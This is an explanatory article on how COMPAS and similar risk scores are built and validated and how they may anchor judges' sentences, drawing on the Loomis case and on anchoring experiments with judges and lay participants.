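# Risk scores as anchors in criminal sentencing, and whether warnings reduce their influence

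## Risk scores in presentence reports

A risk score is a number or category, computed from facts about a defendant, that ranks how likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Probation and parole departments in the United States first used these scores to decide how closely to supervise people and which treatment to offer them. Courts later began using them in sentencing, and in many states judges now receive a score with the presentence report, which describes the defendant's background.

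Critics have objected to the practice on several grounds, including secrecy and racial bias. Another objection is that the scores may influence judges as anchors, the psychological term for numbers that people see shortly before making a numerical judgment and tend to move their judgment towards. A judge who reads a high score may then choose a longer sentence. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known judicial response to complaints about the scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed them at sentencing on condition that written warnings accompany them. How much this influence would matter depends on what the scores mean, and a bar marked 8 out of 10 means less than it appears to.

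The scores in that case came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk and needs assessment that Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it for statewide use in 2012.

### From the interview to the bar chart

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The trial judge ordered a presentence investigation, and the report included a COMPAS assessment.

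A risk assessment uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a study for the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, report that about one-third of the assessment comes from official records, one-third from questions the defendant answers himself and one-third from a scripted interview. In Michigan the probation agent completes COMPAS during the presentence interview. The Michigan Department of Corrections, in *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), explains that this is practical because the COMPAS and presentence interviews cover mostly the same topics.

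Only some of the answers enter the risk scores. Others feed separate scales for needs such as housing or substance abuse. The score for violent reoffending, according to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), combines five items in a weighted sum:

violent risk = − (w₁ × current age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

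Each w is a weight that reflects how strongly that item was associated with later arrests for offences against people in Northpointe's study data. The guide does not print the weights. Both ages have a minus sign, so being younger, or younger at first arrest, raises the sum. The formula omits the offence being sentenced because Northpointe's research found that the current offence adds little to a forecast of general violent reoffending.

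Age can outweigh a long record. The guide describes a 51-year-old man who has five earlier arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences, and who was first arrested at 33. He scores in the top tenth for history of violence, but his violent risk score is only 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, the same record would give him an 8.

The sum means nothing to a reader by itself, so Northpointe converts it to a score by comparing it with the sums of a group of 7,381 offenders, which ran from about −4.1 to 1.9. Northpointe sorts the group's sums from lowest to highest and divides them into ten groups of roughly equal size, called deciles. A defendant whose sum is −1.1 scores 8 because the eighth decile runs from −1.2 to −1.0. That decile spans only about 0.2 points, while the tenth covers everything from −0.6 upwards, so the sums of two people who both score 10 can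 be further apart than those of a person who scores 7 and a person who scores 9.

The result also depends on who is in the comparison group. The 2012 edition offers eight groups, divided by sex and by setting (prison and parole, jail, probation, or a composite), and each agency chooses which one to use. Northpointe warns that if the group consisted of highly violent offenders, a low score would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence. A defence expert in Loomis's case, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

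The judge receives the scores as a bar chart. The Wisconsin Supreme Court described three bars, which show the risks of pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Loomis scored high on all three.

Other states show the judge less. Michigan converts the risk deciles into the words low, medium and high, and the sample report in its manual prints a grid of needs ("Vocational/Education: Highly Probable") with no risk number. Pennsylvania shows even less. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that judges there see a small text box with the words "Additional Information" if the tool rates the defendant as low or high risk, and "NA" if it rates him in between. Some sentencing judges therefore don't receive a number, which an anchor in the strict sense requires.

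Corrections staff can override the computed risk before passing it on. Northpointe expects them to disagree with it in about one case in ten, and encourages them to override it when they do and record why. In a large state study, staff in New York's probation departments overrode it in 1% of cases. The figure alone doesn't show whether they nearly always agreed with the tool or had little time to question it.

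### A rank and not a percentage

A score of 8 places a defendant above roughly 70% of the comparison group and below roughly 20% of it. It does not mean the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. Researchers can find the reoffending rate for people with an 8 only by tracking how many of them reoffend.

New York State has compared risk scores with later arrests and published the counts. In *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, Lansing (2012) checked 16,303 probation cases that opened in 2009 outside New York City for any new felony or misdemeanour arrest within two years of the start of probation. The scores come from a version of the COMPAS general reoffending scale built for the state.

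| Score | Band | Cases | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 1,634 | 9.1% |
| 2 | Low | 1,156 | 16.1% |
| 3 | Low | 1,513 | 19.1% |
| 4 | Low | 1,757 | 22.8% |
| 5 | Medium | 1,465 | 28.1% |
| 6 | Medium | 1,595 | 33.1% |
| 7 | Medium | 1,661 | 36.4% |
| 8 | High | 1,694 | 42.6% |
| 9 | High | 1,797 | 52.6% |
| 10 | High | 2,031 | 64.1% |

Rearrest rates rise with each step in the score, as they should if the scale works. But more than half of the people who scored 8, which counts as "high", had no new arrest within two years, and neither did more than a third of those with the highest score.

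These percentages do not apply directly to a defendant like Loomis. They describe people whom judges in one state, New York, had put on probation, and they count arrests for misdemeanours as well as felonies. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of an offence, since police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest the wrong person. Some people in the study spent part of the two years in jail, where they had less opportunity to be arrested. Lansing found that even within New York, the scale substantially overestimated the likelihood of a new arrest for offenders from their mid-forties onward and for some people convicted under the traffic laws, mostly for drunk driving, and somewhat underestimated it for those aged 16 to 18.

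### How well the scores sort people

Researchers usually summarise a risk tool's accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and an AUC of 1 means that everyone who reoffended scored higher than everyone who did not.

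The New York scale reached 0.71, and the counts in the table reproduce that figure. Of the 5,522 cases in the high band, about 2,970 had a new arrest and about 2,550 did not. Nearly a quarter of everyone who went two years without an arrest had been rated high, and 46% of those with a new arrest had been rated low or medium.

Standards for judging a value of 0.71 differ. Northpointe calls values from 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong" and reports values between 0.65 and 0.74 for its own scales. New York's researchers call a value around 0.70 satisfactory and reserve "strong" for 0.80 and above.

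The usual reference on the predictive accuracy of sentencing tools as a group is a 2022 systematic review of nine instruments by Fazel and colleagues. In studies of more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.75. Smaller studies widened the range to 0.42 to 0.82, where 0.42 is slightly worse than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research published mainly between 2010 and 2025 and still rely on that range for sentencing. For tools used before trial, they report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 from a separate review of six instruments.

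The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool whose percentages were all 20 points too high would have the same AUC as one whose percentages were right. Checking the percentages requires a separate test, called calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% chance of reoffending will reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report measures of calibration. So a judge can often learn that a tool ranks people moderately well without learning how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend.

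### The tools in use

Public debate tends to mislabel these instruments as artificial intelligence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk tools in current use rely on older statistical methods, not machine learning. Outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is close to a simple additive formula. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which dates from the 1990s, remains among the most widely used tools for sentencing and probation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world machine-learning system, and it belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board, which decides on release from prison rather than on sentences.

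Since July 2020, Pennsylvania's sentencing courts have used a points system based on age, sex, earlier convictions, juvenile record and type of offence. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age alone, and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, represents the risk of a new conviction within three years of release and can be calculated by hand. More complex methods may not have replaced these formulas partly because the inputs are few and simple, and simulations comparing machine learning with older methods on this kind of data have given mixed results.

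### What a sentence decides

Loomis's judge had to choose between prison and probation, then set the length of the sentence. He ruled out probation and imposed consecutive terms of four years on one charge and seven on the other, for a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision in the community. The legal maximum was seventeen and a half years. Any period of supervision also needs conditions, such as drug tests, a curfew, or therapy.

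Judges sentence offenders for several purposes. Retribution means giving the offender the punishment he deserves for what he did. General deterrence is meant to discourage other people from committing crimes. Incapacitation prevents crimes by keeping the offender locked up, and rehabilitation is meant to change him so that he commits fewer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that only some of these purposes concern reducing reoffending.

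A forecast is most relevant to incapacitation, because locking up a person who would not have offended prevents no crime. It also helps with rehabilitation, since treatment programmes do most for people at moderate or high risk. It has no bearing on what Loomis deserved for fleeing the police, and very little on whether his punishment would deter anyone else. It can even conflict with desert, because youth raises a risk score but courts often treat youth as a reason to blame a defendant less.

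Risk scores therefore suit some of these decisions better than others. They are best suited to setting the conditions of supervision, which is what corrections departments bought them for. Michigan's corrections department uses them only for that purpose, and its agents do not let the results drive a recommendation of prison or community supervision. The choice between prison and probation is harder because it depends partly on predicting whether a person can live safely in the community, but also on the gravity of the offence. Loomis's presentence report stated that risk scores were not meant to decide either the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them in determining the sentence anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation.

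The score is least useful for deciding the length of a sentence. Its scale has no unit of time, so a score of 8 does not indicate whether four years would be better than six. The score also does not predict the effect of a sentence. Michigan's manual cites research finding that prison does not reduce reoffending after release and in some cases slightly increases it, so a high risk is not in itself evidence that a longer term would make anyone safer in the long run.

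Defenders of risk scores argue that a judge who cares about public safety will guess at the defendant's future with or without a tool, and Northpointe cites a large body of research in which statistical forecasts were more accurate than human ones. This is a good argument for using a score where the judge needs a forecast, but it doesn't support letting the score change the part of a sentence based on what the defendant deserves.

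### Sentencing and bail

Much of the research on how judges respond to risk scores comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial and on what terms. According to Blomberg and colleagues, the two main considerations are whether the defendant is likely to commit an offence while awaiting trial and whether he will return to court. Both require a short-term forecast about someone the law presumes innocent, and punishment should play no part in the decision.

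A bail score addresses most of what the judge has to decide, while a sentencing score addresses only part of it. Bail judges choose among release, detention and a sum of money, but sentencing judges often choose a number of years. If judges detain more high-scoring defendants after a court introduces a bail tool, they may simply be using better information to answer the legal question. Longer prison terms for high-scoring defendants would be harder to defend, because a sentencing judge can give even an accurate score too much weight.

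## How numerical anchors change sentences

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published what became the standard demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune that landed on either 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65.

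Researchers often measure the strength of such an effect with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (average judgment after the high anchor − average judgment after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, using medians as the averages, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the judgments were as far apart as the anchors. Because the index compares two groups who both saw an anchor, it does not show what people would have answered without one.

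### Why a number pulls a judgment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Someone who starts from 65% sees that this is too high and moves down, but stops at the first value that seems plausible. If anything between 25% and 45% seems plausible, they stop at 45%, while someone who starts from 10% moves up and stops at 25%.

This account, called insufficient adjustment, works less well for anchors that are already plausible, because they give people no reason to adjust. Englich (2006) makes this objection in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring research in the courtroom. The objection matters at sentencing because prosecutors usually ask for terms that a judge could impose. The account also requires people to adjust away from an anchor in a single direction, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do.

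A different explanation, which psychologists call selective accessibility, is that people who compare something with an anchor first test whether the anchor could be right, mostly by looking for evidence that fits it. Even if they then reject the anchor, that evidence stays easy to recall and shapes their own answer. For example, a judge who has considered nine months for a repeat shoplifter may have her long record in mind when he chooses a sentence, whereas if he had considered three months, he might be thinking of how little she stole.

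Frederick and Mochon (2012) argued that an anchor changes how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs. Two judges who agree on how serious a theft is may choose different prison terms to express the same opinion, because five months sounds lenient to a judge who has just considered nine months and harsh to one who has just considered three. On this theory, considering another value on the same scale should override the distortion. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had participants compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale. Their later estimates still moved towards the anchor for each object, which counts against the theory.

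People may also assume that a number was mentioned for a reason. When a legally trained prosecutor asks for nine months, a judge can reasonably infer that nine months is close to an appropriate sentence. A judge influenced in this way is using information, not necessarily making a mistake. The simplest proposed explanation, numeric priming, is that a number someone has just seen comes to mind easily and so affects their next answer, whatever the number referred to.

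These explanations lead to different expectations about which numbers should work as anchors and whether a warning should help.

| Explanation | Random number | Warning about the number | Number in a different unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Works if the person starts from it | Helps if it makes the person adjust further | Should not work, since it is no starting value for the answer |
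| Selective recall | Works if the person compares it with the case | Helps only if it prompts a search for contrary evidence | Works only if it brings relevant facts to mind |
| Scale distortion | Works | Does little, since the person's beliefs have not changed | Should not work |
| Inference from the speaker | Should not work if the person knows it is random | Helps if it gives a convincing reason to distrust the number | Works if the number is informative |
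| Numeric priming | Works | Does little, since the number is already in mind | Works |

No single explanation fits all the evidence. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, suggest that selective recall and scale distortion may each explain some cases. Inference can't fully explain anchoring, because the wheel spin influenced estimates about the United Nations without giving any information about it. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results from every field of anchoring research, finds that random numbers have a weaker effect or none. A number from a credible source therefore probably influences people in good part because they believe it is informative.

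### Prosecutors' demands and loaded dice

Sentencing leaves plenty of room for an anchor because the law sets a range but rarely a formula for turning the seriousness of an offence into months. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, who ran the best-known experiments on criminal sentences, gave German judges and other lawyers realistic case files prepared with the help of legal experts. Experienced judges' decisions on the same shoplifting file ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison. Their decisions on a rape case ranged from acquittal to five and a half years.

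In one experiment, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered his demand for 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. The demands were 22 months apart, so the anchoring index was about 0.36, the same as for the wheel. However, the three experiments that Englich and Mussweiler published together in 2001, including this one, were small, with 19, 44 and 16 participants.

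Some judges might still find a student's demand informative, perhaps because he was speaking for the prosecution. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, therefore tested numbers that judges had progressively less reason to consider. In the first test, a journalist telephoned and asked whether the sentence in the rape case would be higher or lower than one year in one version, and three years in another. The larger number led to longer sentences.

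The participants in the next experiment were practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of thirteen years' experience, recruited at a training conference. They read a case file about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, in which the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation. They also read that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants first rated the demand as too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

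Some participants in the previous experiment may not have believed that the number was random. The last experiment therefore had junior lawyers roll a pair of dice and write the result into the questionnaire themselves as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give the same three or nine months. Afterwards, 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but those who rolled the higher number still gave longer sentences.

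Bystranowski and colleagues measure these effects with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average sentences divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much sentences vary within a group. They calculate a d of 0.71 for the 39 judges and prosecutors and 0.80 for the 52 junior lawyers in the dice experiment.

The second of these values can be used to check the anchoring index of 67% that some later writing gives for the dice experiment. The two demands were six months apart, so an index of 67% would put the average sentences four months apart. With a d of 0.80, the standard deviation would then have to be five months. All the sentences lay between one and twelve months, so they could vary that much only if most participants chose a term near one end of the range or the other, and the 67% is therefore very probably too high. A more ordinary standard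 deviation of three months would put the averages 2.4 months apart and the index at 40%, close to the index for the wheel.

Englich reports that experienced judges moved towards the anchor as much as junior lawyers did, and differed only in feeling much more certain of their sentences. Defence lawyers' recommendations also moved towards prosecutors' demands, apparently without the lawyers noticing.

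The procedure may have strengthened these results. In most of the experiments, participants had to judge whether the number was too high or too low before they chose a sentence, which no court requires of a judge. Englich (2005) instead had a spectator shout either "Give him five years" or "Set him free", and this also shifted the sentences. But *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) cites the same study as evidence that the effect can disappear when participants do not first have to assess the number.

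### Experiments with American judges

In the United States, Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie have tested judges in a long series of experiments, most of which asked for sums of money and not for prison terms. Some of the judges read a figure that the law required them to disregard, such as one in a defendant's meritless objection or in inadmissible evidence. Others read about an award in a similar case on a television court show. Bystranowski and colleagues compare each group with judges who saw no such number:

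| Study | Participants | Number the judges saw | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guthrie and colleagues, 2000 | 116 | Figure in a meritless objection | 0.42 |
| Wistrich and colleagues, 2005 | 100 and 75, in two comparisons | Figure in inadmissible evidence | 0.58 and 0.86 |
| Guthrie and colleagues, 2009 | 82 | Award on a television court show | 0.69 |

Some effects were less clear. In a 2006 bankruptcy experiment with 103 participants, the effect size (d) was 0.37, and the margin of error just included zero. Two comparisons from 2015, with about 150 participants each, gave effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.14.

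These samples are larger than the German ones, and the results are similar enough to rule out German law or a single research group as the explanation. The results are weaker evidence about prison terms, because criminal statutes usually set a maximum, while damages often have no upper limit.

### The pooled effect

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 results from 29 experiments on legal decisions. The 8,549 participants included 2,177 legal professionals, a figure that includes 244 law students. In experiments that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, the average effect size (d) was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.73. The average was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) in experiments that compared a high anchor with a low one.

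A d of 0.91 means that, if judgments in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the high-anchor group would give a larger number than a randomly chosen person from the low-anchor group about 74% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The true figure is probably lower, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. A statistical check called trim-and-fill tests for a shortage of small studies with weak results and adds estimated results to make up for it. It added 14 results to each set of comparisons, which lowered the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. With a d of 0.62, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a larger number than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time.

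Neither correction is exact, because these methods perform poorly when the true effect varies between studies. The few unpublished results that Bystranowski and colleagues obtained are also inconclusive. Their average was higher than that of the published results in comparisons with a control group (0.73 against 0.54) but slightly lower in comparisons of high and low anchors (0.81 against 0.92).

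The true effect seems to vary a great deal. Individual values of d ranged from 0.03 to 2.53, and chance differences between samples explain less than half of the variation. Experiments by Franck and colleagues (2017), whose participants included experienced international arbitrators, gave values as far apart as 0.03 and 1.75. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to how a particular number will influence sentences in a particular court.

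Bystranowski and colleagues found few firm patterns in this variation. Legal professionals anchored a little less than laypeople (0.84 against 0.94 in the comparisons of high and low anchors), and anchors had less effect in criminal cases than in civil ones (0.79 against 1.00), but chance could explain both differences. The ten results for prosecutors' demands averaged 0.79. Richer case materials weakened the effect only in the comparisons with a control group (0.43 for long written files against 0.55 for short ones). Real case files are longer still, so the experiments may somewhat overstate the effect of anchors in court.

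In the legal experiments, irrelevant numbers had an average effect of 0.72, compared with 1.08 for figures proposed by one of the parties. Glöckner and Englich (2015) tested the role of relevance most directly by varying it within the same experiment. Imhoff and Nickolaus say that clearly irrelevant anchors had no effect in that experiment, while Bystranowski and colleagues calculate effects of 0.74 for irrelevant anchors and 1.49 for relevant ones, in comparisons of 44 people. Relevance mattered on both accounts, although the dice experiment alone suggests otherwise.

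Outside the law, anchoring has held up better in recent replications than most findings in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a set of classic experiments in many laboratories and found anchoring effects two to three times as large as the originals. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an average difference of 0.825 between responses to high and low anchors, on a measure almost identical to d, and the difference remains large after corrections for publication bias. *Anchoring in economics* pools 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and reports only a moderate effect, smaller than early studies suggested.

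### Two demands in the same case

Most sentencing experiments gave participants one number, but a judge usually hears at least two, from the prosecution and the defence. Englich and her colleagues suspected that speaking first gave the prosecution an unfair advantage, and Englich suggested that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke before the prosecutor.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this with 475 German law students in a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses and method of analysis before collecting the data. The students read a file on a man who had killed his partner's lover by hitting him with a bottle. They saw one sentencing demand from each side, in either order, and then chose a prison term without first being asked whether the demands were too high or too low.

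| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

The demands of the prosecution and defence affected sentences, but the order in which they were made had no detectable effect. When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, average sentences rose by 13 to 15 months, an anchoring index of about 0.3. When the defence asked for 48 months less, they fell by 17 to 18 months, an index of 0.35 to 0.38. So the defence had at least as much influence as the prosecution, whether it spoke first or last.

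When the prosecution spoke first, the standard deviation of the students' sentences was 14 months if the two demands were 30 months apart and 31 months if they were 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that most students did not take the midpoint of the two demands, and that some followed the prosecution while others followed the defence. An average effect of a few months can therefore consist of large effects on some people and almost no effect on others.

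This is the strongest experiment on sentencing demands because it is large and preregistered. It does not show whether the students made a mistake, because both demands came from lawyers who knew the case, and a student unsure of the usual sentence for manslaughter had good reason to take them seriously. The dice experiment rules out that justification but resembles a courtroom much less.

### Anchoring in working courts

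Records from real trials also show that sentences follow prosecutors' demands closely. This is weak evidence of anchoring, since prosecutors ask for more in serious cases, which judges would punish more severely anyway. A better test needs a number that reaches the judge for reasons unconnected with the defendant.

*Judicial Scarring*, a draft paper by Srinivasan (2023), examines 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, from 2011 to 2022. Srinivasan compared judges' other sentences before and after they sentenced someone for first-degree murder with those of judges in the same courthouse who had no such case at the time. He adjusted for the defendant's age, sex and race and for the class of the charge.

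In the ten days after a murder sentencing, a judge's sentences for other felonies were 97 days longer than the comparison predicted, a difference equal to 13% of the average sentence. The difference shrank to 37 days over the following three months. About 6% of defendants came before a judge who had sentenced a murderer within the previous ten days.

The direction of the effect distinguishes it from a contrast effect, in which a burglary might look mild after a murder and receive a shorter sentence. An earlier laboratory study of similar cases had found that contrast effect.

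The effect is smaller than simple numerical anchoring would suggest. First-degree murder in Illinois carries at least 20 years, or about 7,300 days, while the average sentence for the other felonies was 756 days. A shift of 97 days is less than 2% of the distance between them, compared with roughly a third in the experiments on wheels and demands. An anchor so far outside the usual range might have less influence, but Srinivasan also found that the effect was larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer, and probably for those facing more serious charges. Memory of the murderer might explain this pattern, which a number alone would not produce. Srinivasan also considers anger, fear or a changed view of violent crime as alternatives to anchoring.

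He cannot rule out that judges postponed some of their harder cases until the murder case was over. Postponing is difficult because sentencing dates are usually fixed weeks ahead by agreement with both sides, but serious felonies did make up a slightly larger share of the judges' work in those ten days. The study is good evidence that an unrelated case can affect a sentence in a real court, but much weaker evidence about numerical anchors.

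### Anchors in a different unit

Almost all the numbers in the sentencing experiments were sentences in months or years, whether they came from prosecutors, journalists or dice. A participant could therefore adopt the number or move part of the way towards it. A risk score such as 8 out of 10 is not a length of time, so a judge cannot impose it as a sentence.

The anchoring index doesn't work for a risk score either. Suppose that judges who see a score of 10 give sentences averaging 12 months longer than judges who see a score of 2. Dividing 12 months by eight points gives 1.5 months per point, which can't be compared with the wheel's index of 0.36 because it relates two different scales. Using the wheel's index to predict the difference in sentences also fails, because multiplying eight points by 0.36 gives 2.9, and nothing in the theory determines whether that means months or years.

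Research suggests that anchoring weakens when the anchor and the estimate concern different dimensions, such as when people consider whether a building is taller or shorter than a given height and then estimate its width. Englich cites experiments by Strack and Mussweiler (1997) in which the effect depended on whether the dimension changed, and treats them as evidence against numeric priming. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds reduced or absent effects across the literature for anchors from a different dimension. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, adds a preregistered study of 1,968 people whose results suggest the same.

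Two quantities can differ in dimension but share a unit, as height and width do. Reyna and colleagues (2015) came closer to separating dimension from unit in an experiment on damages, where some of the dollar amounts were meaningful to the case and others were not. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated that the effect of a high rather than a low anchor was 0.93 for the meaningful amounts and 0.54 for the meaningless ones. An unrelated number in the right unit may therefore still have some influence, but each comparison had only 44 participants, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. A risk score differs from a sentence in both dimension and unit, because it measures risk rather than punishment and does so in points.

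The classic results therefore do not automatically apply to risk scores. A score could still lengthen a sentence, most obviously because the judge treats it as information about how dangerous the defendant is. Selective recall might add to the effect if a high score makes the defendant's earlier violence easier for the judge to remember than a steady job.

The words attached to a score may matter more than the number. Hans and Reyna (2011) proposed that jurors who award damages first decide whether the plaintiff deserves any, then whether the amount should be low, medium or high, and only then choose a figure that fits. COMPAS also labels its risk bands low, medium and high. A judge who reads "high risk" might therefore lean towards a "high" sentence, even though the label is a forecast and not a recommended punishment. This is a conjecture, because Hans and Reyna were writing about damages,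 but if it is right, it would apply even in states where the judge never sees a number.

A risk score can also affect a sentence indirectly, through the term that a prosecutor or probation officer recommends. If either asks for a longer term because the defendant scored high, the judge hears a number in months, the same unit as the sentence, so the experiments on sentencing demands apply directly. Ebbesen and Konečni (1981), cited by Imhoff and Nickolaus, found that probation officers' recommendations heavily influenced sentences at a felony court in California. To isolate the direct effect of a risk score, researchers have to change the score and keep the rest of the file the same, including any recommended term.

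## What happens when people see an altered or added risk score

Researchers isolate the effect of a risk score in two ways. They can alter the score, so that two groups read about the same defendant but see different scores, or they can add a score for only one group. The results may differ because people can respond to the score's value or to its mere presence, which can make them think about risk. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, separates the same two effects.

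Both methods can show that people respond to a risk score, but more evidence is needed to show that they are wrong to do so, because the score is supposed to carry information.

### Bias or sensible use of information

Suppose a judge reads a file and puts the defendant's chance of reoffending at 30%. She then sees a score that implies 50% and revises her estimate to 40%. Psychologists measure such a change with the weight of advice:

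weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight here is (40 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.5, because the judge moved halfway towards the score. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it.

Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how accurate the score is. If it is as accurate as the judge and they tend to make different mistakes, averaging the two estimates is sensible because some of the mistakes cancel out. If the score is a random number, moving towards it only adds error. Between these extremes, as long as the errors are independent and neither estimate is consistently too high or too low, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is:

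best weight = judge's average squared error ÷ (judge's average squared error + score's average squared error)

If the score and the judge have equal typical errors, the best weight for the score is 0.5. If the score's typical error is twice the judge's, its average squared error is four times as large, and the best weight falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2.

In practice the judge's and the tool's errors overlap, because the judge has already read about the age and criminal record that the tool uses. This makes the score less useful as a second opinion. In the last example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would lower the best weight from 0.2 to zero. The judge also has information that the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention that remorse and gang tattoos might improve a judge's forecast, while demeanour and fatigue might distort it.

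Whether people give a risk score too much weight depends on how informative the score is. To test for bias, researchers have to vary this, for example by telling some people that a number comes from a validated tool and others that a computer picked it at random. People who treat the number as information should ignore it when they know it is random. The dice experiment applied this test to sentencing demands, but most experiments on risk scores have used scores that participants had reason to believe.

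Psychologists call it automation bias when people give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, or fail to check it. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard useful output, often because they have seen the machine make a mistake.

### The same defendants with higher and lower scores

In a 2019 experiment, the computer scientists Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo altered defendants' COMPAS scores and left the rest of their profiles unchanged. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant earned a dollar, plus two more if they got over 65% of the predictions right.

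Participants all read about the same 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal history, followed by a COMPAS score. One group saw scores 3 points below the real ones and the other saw scores 3 points above, but no displayed score went below 0 or above 10. Participants then scored each defendant's risk themselves and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years.

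The group that saw lowered scores gave an average rating of 3.88 (95% confidence interval 3.39 to 4.36), and the group that saw raised scores gave an average of 5.96 (5.36 to 6.56). The first average is 35% below the second. Vaccaro and Waldo report the difference as 42.3% because they divide it by the midpoint of the two averages.

They also report an average anchoring index of 56.71%, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The displayed scores were never more than 6 points apart, and the limits at 0 and 10 brought some of them closer together:

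| Real score | Lowered score | Raised score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 to 7 | 3 points lower | 3 points higher | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

The ratings differed by 2.08 points, so the index must be at least 2.08 ÷ 6, or about 0.35. If the 40 defendants' real scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the average gap would be 5.1 points and the index 0.41. For the index to reach 0.567, the average gap would have to be 3.7 points, and nearly all the defendants would need real scores of 1, 9 or 10.

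Vaccaro and Waldo apparently calculated an index for each defendant and then averaged the 40 results. This gives more weight to defendants with a small gap between their displayed scores, because a 2-point difference in ratings produces an index of 0.33 when the gap is 6 and 0.67 when it is 3. But if the scores were evenly spread and the ratings differed by the same amount for every defendant, the average would be only 0.43. A result of 0.567 would require the ratings to differ most for the defendants whose displayed scores differed least, which seems unlikely. Vaccaro and Waldo also give an index of 67% for the dice experiment, but the average sentences they quote, five and eight months, give 50%. An index of about 0.4 is a safer reading of their own experiment, and it is close to the index for the wheel of fortune.

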